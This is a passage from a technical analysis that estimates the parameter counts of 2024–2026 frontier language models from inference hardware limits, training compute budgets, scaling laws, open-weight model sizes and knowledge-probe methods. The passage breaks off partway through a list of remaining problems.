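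If this is right, it would explain why OpenAI called the model compute-intensive, hesitated to keep selling it, and did not offer it as a reasoning model, which has to write many more tokens per answer. But no reasoning version of GPT-4.5 appeared after the racks arrived, so hardware is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Evidence that the model ran much faster than 44 tokens per second in early 2025 would point to a smaller model.

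### Accepting slower or dearer service

The bound depends heavily on the assumed speed of 80 tokens per second. Halving the speed raises the bound by a factor of 2.5 for H100 and GB200 and 3 for GB300, because reading the caches takes a fixed amount of time and all the extra time goes to reading weights. A developer with Hopper servers could have offered a model of 3 trillion parameters to customers willing to accept slower output.

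An operator can also give each user faster output by serving fewer users at once. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from NVIDIA's newest rack. The rack generated about 49,000 tokens per second in total when serving 1,536 requests at once, but each user received only 32 tokens per second. With five requests, each user received 161. A vendor's record for total output is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is fast enough to use.

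Accepting slow generation works less well for reasoning and RL. When an agent calls tools for hours, any delay per token adds up over all the tokens it writes, and a developer training such an agent has to wait through that delay in every training round.

### Spreading experts across servers

DeepSeek spreads each layer across many servers instead of keeping it inside one domain. The DeepSeek-V3 technical report describes decoding on at least 320 GPUs in 40 servers, with each GPU holding one expert from each layer. All the GPUs read their share of the weights at the same time, so tokens don't have to wait for one server after another. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) includes this method, called wide expert parallelism, in its public benchmark.

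In the example, the 16 H100 servers would act as one group of 128 GPUs, which could read all of their memory in 24 milliseconds, compared with 203 milliseconds for a pass through the pipeline. At 80 tokens per second, that leaves 13.6 milliseconds for the two expert exchanges in every layer. With 100 layers, each of the 200 exchanges could take at most 68 microseconds over the slow network, and the slowest of the 128 GPUs would determine the time. At 40 tokens per second, the limit rises to about 255 microseconds, which is much easier to meet.

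At Epoch's fitted efficiency, the reads alone would take 80 milliseconds, so the model would run at no more than 35 tokens per second, still far faster than the pipeline's 4. The limits in the table's Hopper rows therefore apply to only one way of arranging a model, and a developer willing to engineer around them could have exceeded them several times over. This method requires a large serving unit that needs heavy traffic to fill it and stalls when any of its servers stalls. Nobody has published results for this method with a model near 10 trillion parameters.

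### Moving the cache out of HBM

Caches take up half the memory in the bound, but operators can store some of them elsewhere. An agent often waits seconds or minutes for a tool to finish, leaving its cache unused. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on one server with eight B300 GPUs. The server handled 512 coding sessions at a time for eight hours per configuration. With caches on shared flash storage, it produced 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour as with HBM alone. The share of successful requests that received a first token within five seconds rose from 44 to 97 percent.

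Most of the benefit came from avoiding repeated work. With HBM alone, 60 percent of the prefill was recomputation of text the server had already processed in the same session. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so other workloads may gain less.

Moving caches to CPU memory works only for idle conversations. A GB200 rack can return one 29-gigabyte cache from CPU memory to the GPUs in about 2 milliseconds, too quickly for a user to notice, but reading all 290 caches this way at every step would take 0.6 seconds. Active caches therefore have to stay in HBM, and the chips still have to read the weights. Moving idle caches out makes room for more users and lets the weights fill more than half of the memory, but it cannot raise the 43-trillion limit that bandwidth sets for a GB200 rack.

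### Network delay and arithmetic

The bound counts only memory reads. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, argues that for a model spread over many chips, the delay of each exchange between them eventually limits speed. For short prompts and a dense model, the time per step in this analysis is

layers × exchanges per layer × 2 × hop time × (√GPUs − 1) + the longer of memory time and arithmetic time.

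A hop, one transfer between neighboring chips, takes about a microsecond at best. A standard layer needs four exchanges between chips. Adding chips shortens the memory and arithmetic times but lengthens the exchanges, so every model has a number of chips beyond which adding more makes it slower.

With 100 layers, the example model needs about 6 milliseconds for exchanges and 8.7 for reading its weights on the 72 chips of a GB200 rack, or 14.7 in total. By the formula, about 135 chips would be fastest, but the total would fall only to 13.1 milliseconds. A second rack would probably not help, because it would add slower links that the formula does not include. By this measure, one rack is close to the right size for a model of 10 trillion parameters. These figures are approximate because the formula describes dense models, and the exchanges of an MoE model differ in detail.

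The same 6 milliseconds lowers the speed of the largest models in the table from just over 80 tokens per second to about 73 on both racks. Network delay therefore has a modest effect on speed inside a rack, but it would have a large effect for a model whose layers are each spread over many servers.

Arithmetic becomes the limit when an operator serves enough users at once. Erdil calculates the number of tokens per pass at which arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights:

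tokens per pass = bytes per parameter × FLOP/s per chip ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth per chip).

For a dense model in FP4 on GB200, this comes to about 310. The chips read all the parameters of an MoE model but use only the active ones for each token, so the example's sparsity raises the figure to about 2,400. The 290 long conversations that fit in the rack produce fewer than half that many tokens per pass, even with speculative decoding, so memory is the tighter limit. With conversations of 8,000 tokens, the rack would have room for more than 4,000 users and would reach its computing limit long before it ran out of memory.

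This objection changes which parameters matter. When arithmetic is the limit, a developer can raise total parameters at almost no extra cost by making the model sparser, but when memory is the limit, total parameters and context length both add to the cost. In Erdil's model, running at the fastest possible speed costs about three times as much per token as the arithmetic alone.

### What benchmarks show about model size

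If the size of the domain limits the size of the model, the rack's advantage should be small for models that fit in one server and grow sharply for larger ones. Published results roughly fit this pattern.

A rack adds no throughput per GPU when the model fits in a single server and only total output matters. DeepSeek-R1, which has the same 671 billion parameters as DeepSeek-V3, fits in an 8-chip Blackwell server with memory to spare. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a table of MLPerf results, lists about 7,300 tokens per second per GPU for a B200 server and about 6,800 for a GB200 rack. For the next version of the chip, the figures are 8,800 in a server and 8,700 in a rack.

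The GB300 rack has a larger advantage over an H200 server when models are larger and users want fast answers. NVIDIA reports results from AgentX, SemiAnalysis' benchmark of recorded coding sessions, that compare the two at the same electrical power. The rack delivered up to 15 times the server's output on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and up to 80 times on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. V4-Pro's four-bit weights take 0.8 to 0.9 terabytes of the H200 server's 1.13 terabytes of memory, leaving a little space for caches. Kimi K3's weights take at least 1.4 terabytes and do not fit.

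The bound would predict a jump like the one from 15 to 80 when a model outgrows its domain. Both are "up to" figures from NVIDIA, which sells the racks, and they compare systems at the speed per user that most favors the newer one. They probably overstate the typical gain, but a fivefold increase between models less than a factor of two apart in size is hard to explain by the choice of speed alone. On a different benchmark, Artificial Analysis' AgentPerf, NVIDIA reports that a GB300 rack runs up to 20 times as many V4-Pro agents per megawatt as an H200 server.

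### Epoch's Inference Performance Index

FLOP/s is a poor guide to any of this. Li's *Inference Performance Index* (2026), which Epoch AI published in November 2026, instead rates chips by arithmetic, memory and the links between chips. It estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. According to a Russian-language summary, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each request in the modeled workload has 262,000 cached tokens and about 1,000 new ones to process.

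By this measure a GB300 chip is worth about 25 H100s, as Nexithon Technologies reports, although it has only 2.5 times the FP8 speed. It is worth 8 H200s. The two figures differ so much because caches can use only the memory left after the model's weights are loaded. A model with 1 trillion parameters takes 500 gigabytes in NVFP4, which leaves about 17 gigabytes per chip for caches in an H100 server, 79 in an H200 server and 271 in a GB300 rack. Small differences in total memory become large differences in the memory that remains, so these ratios depend on the size of the model.

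The index also separates the gain from the chip from the gain from the rack. A GB300 chip in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of nearly the same chip in an 8-chip server. The larger domain therefore accounts for roughly a factor of 2 in the 25-fold gain over the H100, and the better chip accounts for the remaining factor of 13. The rack would account for much more of the gain with a model of 10 trillion parameters, which no 8-chip server can hold.

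These are modeled capacities, and the index does not account for how well software uses the hardware. When Epoch checked the index against Kimi K3, a GB300's real throughput was about half the modeled figure.

*Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026) applies the index to the chips that companies have bought, to measure how quickly the industry's ability to run agents has grown. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, capacity grew by a factor of 4.6, with a 90 percent range of 4.2 to 5.1, while total FP8 speed grew by a factor of 2.6. Blackwell chips accounted for about 73 percent of the capacity by mid-2026 but only 50 percent of the FP8 speed. Google's seventh-generation TPUs supplied another 14 percent of the capacity.

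Epoch expects slower growth from here. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, a smaller increase than that of total capacity. The move from Hopper to Blackwell was also an unusually large step.

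## Working out the size that the training budget justifies

A GB200 rack can run models well above 10 trillion parameters at a useful speed, but a developer benefits only if it can afford to train such a model properly. The training run costed above trains the example model on 25 trillion tokens, or about 19 per active parameter. By the estimates below, a model of this design should be trained on about six times as many tokens. A developer with that budget would do better with a model less than half the size.

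### From a cluster to a FLOP budget

The budget is the amount of useful arithmetic that a cluster can do during a training run:

budget = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilization.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in FP8, would deliver about 6 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40 percent utilization.

Utilization is the least certain of these factors, and 40 percent is generous. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on Llama 3.1 405B, gives 38 to 43 percent of peak speed in BF16, which is only about 20 percent of peak speed in FP8. A dense model on newer software can reach the assumed 40 percent. With the 16 percent estimated earlier for an MoE model on H100s and 90 percent goodput, the same cluster's budget falls to 2.2 × 10^26.

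A forecaster can tolerate an error of that size because the best model size grows only with the square root of the budget. Cutting the budget to 36 percent of the first estimate cuts the best size to 60 percent of its original value.

### From a budget to a number of parameters

*Parameters vs FLOPs*, a 2025 Apple study by Abnar, Shah and colleagues, checked the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token for MoE models against a count of the operations in each part of the network. The two agreed closely at every level of sparsity, and the gap shrank as models grew.

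A fixed budget therefore fixes the product of active parameters and tokens, and the developer has to decide how to divide it. The usual guide is a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many small training runs. For dense models the standard form is

loss = E + A ÷ parameters^α + B ÷ tokens^β.

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by using too small a model, and the third is the loss added by training on too few tokens. When a developer enlarges the model on a fixed budget, the second term falls and the third rises. The compute-optimal size is where the two changes cancel.

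Suppose that this point always comes at the same number of tokens per active parameter, r. Then tokens = r × active parameters, the budget is 6 × r × (active parameters)², and

active parameters = √(budget ÷ (6 × r)).

With a budget of 6 × 10^26 and r = 120, dividing the budget by 6r gives 8.3 × 10^23, and the square root of that is about 0.91 trillion active parameters. The model should train on 120 tokens per active parameter, or about 110 trillion tokens. At 8x sparsity it has 7.3 trillion parameters in total. Quadrupling the budget would double both the model's size and the number of training tokens.

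### Where the ratios come from

The idea of a fixed ratio goes back to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind study known as Chinchilla. It concluded that developers should increase parameters and training tokens in nearly equal proportion. For a budget of 10^25 FLOP, it recommended 280 billion parameters and 6.8 trillion tokens, or 24 tokens per parameter. It judged a trillion-parameter model unlikely to be the best choice below about 10^26 FLOP. The rule of thumb people took from it is 20 tokens per parameter.

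Meta repeated the exercise on its own data to choose the size of Llama 3.1 405B:

1. It trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP.
2. At each budget, it fitted a parabola to loss against model size and took the lowest point as the best model.
3. It fitted a power law to the number of tokens that these best models had used.
4. It extended the power law to its real budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

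The answer was 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. We round this to 40 for dense models.

MoE models need more training tokens per active parameter than dense models. Abnar and colleagues trained models with between 0 and 98 percent of their experts inactive, on budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. As sparsity increased, the best total number of parameters rose and the best number of active parameters fell. A sparser model does less arithmetic per token, so the same budget trains it on more tokens.

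On the paper's graphs, the best number of tokens per active parameter is about 3 times the dense value at 8x sparsity and about 6 times at 30x. Multiplying Meta's 40 tokens per parameter by 3 and by 6 gives 120 and 240. The multipliers are read from curves, since the paper does not print them, and the results combine Apple's small experiments with Meta's dense models. Abnar and colleagues also measure sparsity by counting experts, which leaves out the parameters that every token uses. In their design, a model that uses one expert in 8 has about 6 times as many total parameters as active ones, and a model that uses one in 30 has about 23 times as many.

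### Budgets from 2024 to 2026

The next table applies r = 120 and 8x sparsity to plausible training budgets for the largest models in each of three years. The cluster sizes assume 90 days of training at 40 percent of peak FP8 throughput. The last column repeats the serving limits for NVFP4 weights at 80 tokens per second.

| Year of model | Budget (FLOP) | H100s needed | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Serving limit on that year's hardware |
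|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 × 10^26 | 32,000 | 0.53T | 4.2T | 63T | 1.1T to 1.3T (Hopper servers) |
| 2025 | 6 × 10^26 | 100,000 | 0.91T | 7.3T | 110T | 2.9T (B200 servers), then 27T (GB200 racks) |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 210,000 | 1.3T | 10.7T | 160T | 20T to 27T (Blackwell racks) |

The example model is the last row, rounded down to 10 trillion.

Hardware limited model size most in 2024, when the compute-optimal model was more than three times as large as Hopper servers could run at 40 tokens per second. In theory, four H200 servers could have run that model at this speed, but at Epoch AI's fitted efficiency they would have reached only about 12 tokens per second. In 2023, the compute-optimal size and the hardware limit roughly matched. A training budget of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is plausible for a model released that year, justifies about 1.3 trillion total parameters, the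 same as the limit for a pair of H100 servers.

A developer in that position could stay within the serving limit and train for longer. A model with 1.3 trillion total and 0.16 trillion active parameters would have needed 205 trillion training tokens to use up the 2024 budget, more than three times as many as the best-sized model needed. Or the developer could make the model less sparse. Abnar and colleagues found that when the total number of parameters is fixed, a larger budget lowers the best sparsity, because adding active parameters makes better use of the extra computing. With 0.65 trillion active parameters, the budget would cover about 50 trillion tokens, but serving each token would take four times as much arithmetic.

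Developers do seem to have trained smaller models on more tokens than the scaling laws recommended. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, they did so because demand for AI products after the release of GPT-4 made running models a large part of total spending. Epoch's example is Meta's Llama 3 70B, which used more training compute than Llama 2 70B but was no larger.

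By 2026 the constraint no longer applied to a model at 8x sparsity, and the budget is now the binding limit. At 1,000 TFLOP/s per GPU and 90 percent goodput, a training run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP takes about 186,000 Blackwell GPUs (some 2,600 racks) for 90 days. At the same prices and speeds as before, that costs around $750 million, compared with $110 million for the 25-trillion-token run.

If the developer trained on 200,000 H100s at the measured MoE speed instead, its budget would be only 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which justifies about 0.8 trillion active and 6.3 trillion total parameters. So 10 trillion total parameters is near the upper end of what Hopper clusters could have justified for a 2026 model, unless their owners had much better software than NVIDIA has published.

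### When the data runs out

The formula assumes that every training token is new. The 2026 model needs about 160 trillion tokens, and nobody outside the labs knows whether they have that much. A working assumption is 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text and the rest from images, audio and video. That is generous compared with published runs such as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which trained on 25 trillion.

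With 200 trillion tokens, an 8x model runs out of new data at a budget of about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. A 30x model needs twice as many tokens per active parameter, so it runs out at half that budget, 1 × 10^27 FLOP. At the 2026 budget, the 30x model would need about 230 trillion tokens. Scarce data is therefore a reason to prefer lower sparsity.

A developer that runs short can go through its data more than once, and each full pass is called an epoch. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated data with fresh data on models of 23 to 361 million parameters. They found that a token in its second epoch is worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after

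2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24

epochs, which is about 4 to 5 for small training budgets and 10 for large ones. Their fitted optimum for a fixed pool of data increases the model and the number of epochs together, each roughly with the square root of the budget, until the loss stops improving at around the same number of epochs. Up to that point the number of tokens per parameter hardly changes, so the formula above still gives the right size.

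Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put more of the extra computing into model size. They modify the standard law with a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. Past a certain budget, their law gives a larger model and fewer epochs. They tested this by training the models that different laws gave. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the Chinchilla law gave 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, while theirs gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. The larger model had a lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error), 17.7 against 20.4.

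These two results conflict less than they seem to, because the recommendations diverge mainly at three epochs or more. Suppose that the developer of the 2026 model has only 100 trillion unique tokens, so that it is short by a factor of 1.6. It can make up the shortfall in three ways:

| Response | Epochs | Active parameters | Total at 8x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the data | 1.6 | 1.3T | 10.7T |
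| Split the shortfall evenly | 1.3 | 1.7T | 14T |
| Enlarge the model | 1 | 2.2T | 17T |

Splitting the shortfall is a compromise between the two papers, and neither derives it. At 1.6 epochs, their evidence mostly supports repeating the data, so the best size barely changes. The choice matters only at the larger budgets of later years.

Both studies used dense models, so it is unclear whether the penalty for repetition in an MoE model depends on active or total parameters, which differ eightfold here. For 1.6 epochs over 100 trillion tokens, Chai and Xiong's formula gives a penalty of about 0.001 bits per byte even with total parameters. That is less than the smallest difference they could detect, though this case is far outside the formula's range. How a developer repeats its data may matter more. When Chai and Xiong replayed each portion of the data several times in a row instead of spreading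 the repeats over the run, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

### How stable the ratio is

Using 40, 120 and 240 for budgets of 10^27 FLOP assumes that the best ratio does not change with scale. In the standard law it changes as

tokens per parameter ∝ budget^((α − β) ÷ (α + β)).

The optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters stays constant as the budget grows only if loss falls equally fast with parameters (exponent α) and with tokens (exponent β). If α is larger, the ratio rises with the budget, and if β is larger, it falls. Small errors in the exponents add up over many factors of ten in budget, and published fits disagree even on whether the ratio rises or falls.

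In Meta's fit, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters rises slowly with the budget. The number of tokens grows as the budget to the power 0.53, so the ratio would rise by about a quarter between 3.8 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. For an 8x model, that means roughly 150 tokens per active parameter and 9.7 trillion total parameters instead of 10.7 trillion. The fit is also sensitive to small changes in the exponent. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives an exponent of 0.53 and a multiplier of 0.29, which yield 10.5 trillion tokens at Meta's budget. Getting the published 16.55 trillion takes an exponent of about 0.538. Using 0.53 instead lowers the ratio at that budget from 41 to 17.

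Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, argue for a steeper rise. They trained about 1,000 small models, using some 3 million H100-hours, and fitted a law called Farseer. Unlike Chinchilla's law, Farseer lets the rate at which extra data helps vary with model size. On six runs outside the fitted range, including one with 25 billion parameters, Farseer's average error was 0.5 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for Chinchilla's law. According to Li and colleagues, the rule of 20 holds only for budgets of about 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP, and the best ratio keeps rising at larger budgets.

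Farseer has nine fitted constants to Chinchilla's five, so its better fit inside the range is not surprising. Its accuracy outside the range is better evidence, but the largest model tested had about a fiftieth as many parameters as the example has active parameters. Li and colleagues also point out that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. That is weak support for Farseer, because developers who want models that are cheap to serve would do the same whatever the best ratio was.

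By contrast, the scaling law of Sarkar and colleagues implies that the best ratio of tokens to parameters shrinks as the budget grows, because in their fit loss falls about twice as fast with tokens as with total parameters (exponents of 0.207 and 0.105). The results look sensible within reach of their experiments. For 256 B200s running for 20 days, they chose a model with 14.5 billion active parameters, 23x sparsity and 98 tokens per active parameter. But applying the same formula to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP at 8x sparsity gives about 2 tokens per active parameter and a model of more than 70 trillion total parameters. That result is not a sound basis for choosing a model's size, because the largest run behind the formula used 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a millionth of the budget.

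A constant ratio is therefore a cautious compromise between fits that disagree, and no direct evidence supports it at this scale. Meta's experience is the most reassuring, because it extrapolated its results by a factor of 3,800 and found that the scaling law only slightly underestimated the finished model's benchmark performance. The MoE multipliers have to be extrapolated much further, by a factor of about a million.

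The best number of tokens per parameter also depends on the kind of data. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted Farseer's formula to 117 training runs on program code and found that the best ratio was substantially higher than for ordinary text, and that the gap widened with the budget. Leading developers now sell their models largely as coding agents and probably train on a lot of code. If so, their best ratio is higher than Meta's, the best model size for a given budget is smaller, and they run out of data sooner.

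### Whether frontier models are highly sparse

The leading American labs do not publish their sparsity, so the choice of 8x needs justification. One reason to choose a higher figure is that the best open models, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, have sparsities of about 30x. Sarkar and colleagues also found that, even after accounting for communication, the best sparsity was between about 12x and 27x on clusters of 128 to 1,024 B200s. Those clusters used 8-chip servers, and 72-chip racks should make sparse models cheaper to train, which would raise the best sparsity further.

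There are also reasons to favor denser models. Chinese developers have less computing power, so they cannot train many active parameters, and sparsity lets them use the rest of a server's memory with little extra compute. A lab with a much larger training budget and the same memory would do better with more active parameters. Sparser models also need more data, and in Sarkar and colleagues' model of a 512-GPU cluster, the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per useful FLOP as the densest. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser models with the same pretraining loss, although they did equally well on most other tasks.

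For the 2026 budget, 30x sparsity would mean 0.95 trillion active and about 28 trillion total parameters. That is just over the 27-trillion limit for two GB200 racks and well over the limit for GB300, and training the model would take more data than the assumed supply. An intermediate sparsity, such as 12x to 15x, would satisfy both the hardware and data limits, so a 2026 model could well have more than 10 trillion parameters without a larger budget.

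### How much the answer moves

The table below keeps the budget at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and varies the other assumptions.

| Assumption | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, Meta's ratio | 40 | 2.3T | 2.3T | 93T |
| 8x, half the central ratio | 60 | 1.9T | 15T | 114T |
| 8x, central estimate | 120 | 1.3T | 10.7T | 161T |
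| 8x, twice the central ratio | 240 | 0.95T | 7.6T | 228T |
| 23x, Sarkar and colleagues' ratio | 98 | 1.5T | 34T | 146T |
| 30x, ratio from the Apple graphs | 240 | 0.95T | 28T | 228T |

Among the MoE rows, active parameters vary by a factor of 2 and total parameters by a factor of more than 4. Most of the uncertainty about the total comes from sparsity, which the budget does not determine. A forecaster who knows only the budget should therefore estimate active parameters first and give the total as a range.

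A real model can also be somewhat larger or smaller than its best size with little effect on its loss. Meta found that the curves of loss against model size became flatter around the minimum as budgets grew, so moderate changes in the split between parameters and tokens hardly affected the result. It therefore rounded 402 billion parameters up to 405 billion. For the same reason, a developer worried about serving costs could choose a model well below 10 trillion parameters.

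## Comparing the estimate with models that exist

Anyone can download an open-weight model and count its parameters, so these models offer a test of the method.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity | Weights in FP8 | Weights at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 0.67T | 37B | 18x | 0.67 TB | 0.34 TB |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04T | 33B | 32x | 1.04 TB | 0.52 TB |
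| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | 0.55T | 55B | 10x | 0.55 TB | 0.28 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6T | 49B | 33x | 1.6 TB | 0.8 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8T | 104B | 27x | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 0.69T | 33B | 21x | 0.69 TB | 0.34 TB |

The Kimi K2 counts come from *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for the Korean government's "sovereign AI" project. Mistral Large 4, from France, also has about 1 trillion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model in late 2026, has the same counts as Kimi K3, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The counts match because Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more post-training, as The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports.

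### Whether open models stop at the server's edge

Until mid-2026, the largest open models stayed close to what one 8-chip Hopper server can hold. DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 is slightly too big for an H100 server (0.64 terabytes) but fits easily in an H200 server (1.13 terabytes). Kimi K2 in FP8 nearly fills the H200 server, and V4-Pro fits only with four-bit weights.

Kimi K3 broke the pattern in July 2026, because even its four-bit weights are too large for an H200 server. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running it on groups of 64 or more chips with fast links between them. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) mentions another MoE model, with 2.4 trillion parameters, which its developer previewed three days after the K3 announcement.

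Small training budgets explain the earlier sizes about as well as the servers do. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2*, 2025). At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 53 days on 2,048 H100s at the speed estimated earlier for MoE models. A 2026 frontier training budget is about 400 times as large. Nemotron 3 Ultra is even stronger evidence that servers did not set the earlier sizes. It has 0.55 trillion parameters, but NVIDIA makes the racks, and a pair of them could serve a model about 50 times as large, so hardware cannot have limited its size.

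Memory may still explain why sparsity rose. Between DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Pro, total parameters grew by a factor of 2.4 and active parameters by only 1.3, as expected if the developer had more spare memory than computing power.

Kimi K2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra also allow a direct check of the compute-optimal formula, because their developers published each model's size and number of training tokens. The check uses 240 tokens per active parameter for Kimi K2, whose sparsity is close to 30x, and 120 for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

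| Model | Training budget (FLOP) | Active parameters by the formula | Real active parameters | Real tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 46B | 33B | about 480 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.6 × 10^24 | 96B | 55B | about 360 |

The formula overestimates the sizes of the two models by factors of 1.4 and 1.7. Both developers trained smaller models on more tokens than it recommends, either to make serving cheaper or because the best ratio of tokens to parameters is above 120 and 240. In either case, a forecaster can expect the formula to overestimate the sizes of closed models by a similar factor, roughly 1.5. But this correction is based on only two models, and neither developer had a frontier budget.

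The same formula implies a compute budget of about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Kimi K3, or twice that if Moonshot kept K2's ratio of tokens to parameters. Training on that budget would take 7,000 to 14,000 H100s for 90 days, a plausible cluster for a company of Moonshot's size.

### Statements and rumors about closed models

For closed models, the most useful evidence is what a developer discloses about its own hardware, which gives a hardware budget but not the model's size. Statements by people with partial access are the next most useful.

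In April 2026 Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, said that Grok 4.20 has 0.5 trillion parameters, Claude Sonnet 1 trillion and Claude Opus 5 trillion. He also listed models in training with 6 and 10 trillion parameters. Musk can look up the Grok figure, but he could know the Claude figures only secondhand, and he competes with Anthropic.

Remarks from people less directly involved are harder to use. *We're serving trillion parameter models that are internal for OpenAI today* (Zephyr, 2026) quotes a speaker who mentioned GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as examples, but the remark fits any size from about 1 trillion parameters upward.

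Rumors are weaker evidence than these. *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, an article from the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻, relays claims from X that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship OpenAI released in September 2026, has about 10 trillion parameters. A similar figure circulates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. No named source for either figure is known to have seen the model's specifications, so a forecaster should not use them as data.

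### Estimating size from what a model knows

Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI (and a different Li from the author of Epoch AI's index), tried to measure closed models from the outside. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, starts from the observation that a model can work out the answer to a reasoning problem but has to store an arbitrary fact, such as the year a small museum opened. Earlier research found that models store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model that knows more obscure facts should therefore have more parameters. The first version of the method worked as follows:

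1. Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. An easy question asks who composed the ballet *Giselle*. A hard one asks for the research field of a little-known computer scientist and one piece of evidence, such as a paper.
2. Six reference models, ranging from 0.5 billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, determined the tiers. A question went into a model's tier if that model answered it correctly and the next smaller one did not. The hardest tier holds the questions that none of the six could answer.
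3. Another AI model graded the answers. A correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, with half a point for some partly correct ones. The final score was the average of the seven tier averages.
4. Li fitted a line to the scores of 89 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 0.132 + 0.147 × log10(total parameters in billions).

5. Solving the equation for the number of parameters turns a closed model's score into a size.

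This gave 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6. Because the fit is logarithmic, a small difference in score becomes a large difference in estimated size. On this line, a model with 9.7 trillion parameters would score about 72 percent, and one with 1.6 trillion, the size of the largest open model in the fit, would score about 60 percent. The conclusion that GPT-5.5 was six times as large as any model used in the fit therefore rested on a lead of about 12 points.

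Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran Li's code and found two faults that changed the result. The first was that the code raised negative tier averages to zero, although Li's paper stated that they could fall below zero. This floor mostly helped small models, which often guess and get the answer wrong. Removing it lowered scores from about 0.05 to about −0.39 for models under a billion parameters, but only from 0.57 to 0.51 for models above 500 billion.

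Removing the floor makes the line almost twice as steep, so a tenfold increase in size adds 28 points instead of 15. A 10-point lead then means that a model is 2.3 times as large, instead of 4.8 times.

The other fault was in the questions. Sturgeon and Chan removed 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, most of them from the harder tiers. In 86 cases, at least two established researchers shared the name in the question. Another question asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have one.

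With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, and the one for Claude Opus 4.7 came to about 1.1 trillion. The uncertainty also widened, with a 90 percent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro of 0.26 to 8.4 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan take the change as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices to size frontier models, and they do not put forward 1.5 trillion as GPT-5.5's size.

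Li then revised the paper. The new version scores both wrong answers and refusals as zero, so the floor no longer matters. It also drops 89 faulty questions and uses 93 open models. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The model has now had three central estimates (9.7, 1.5 and 4.7 trillion) from nearly the same answers.

Three problems remain in the revision:

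- **Few large models to calibrate on.** Only Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, at about 1 trillion parameters, and V4-Pro anchor the upper end of the line. Adding Kimi K3 would extend it to 2.8 trillion.
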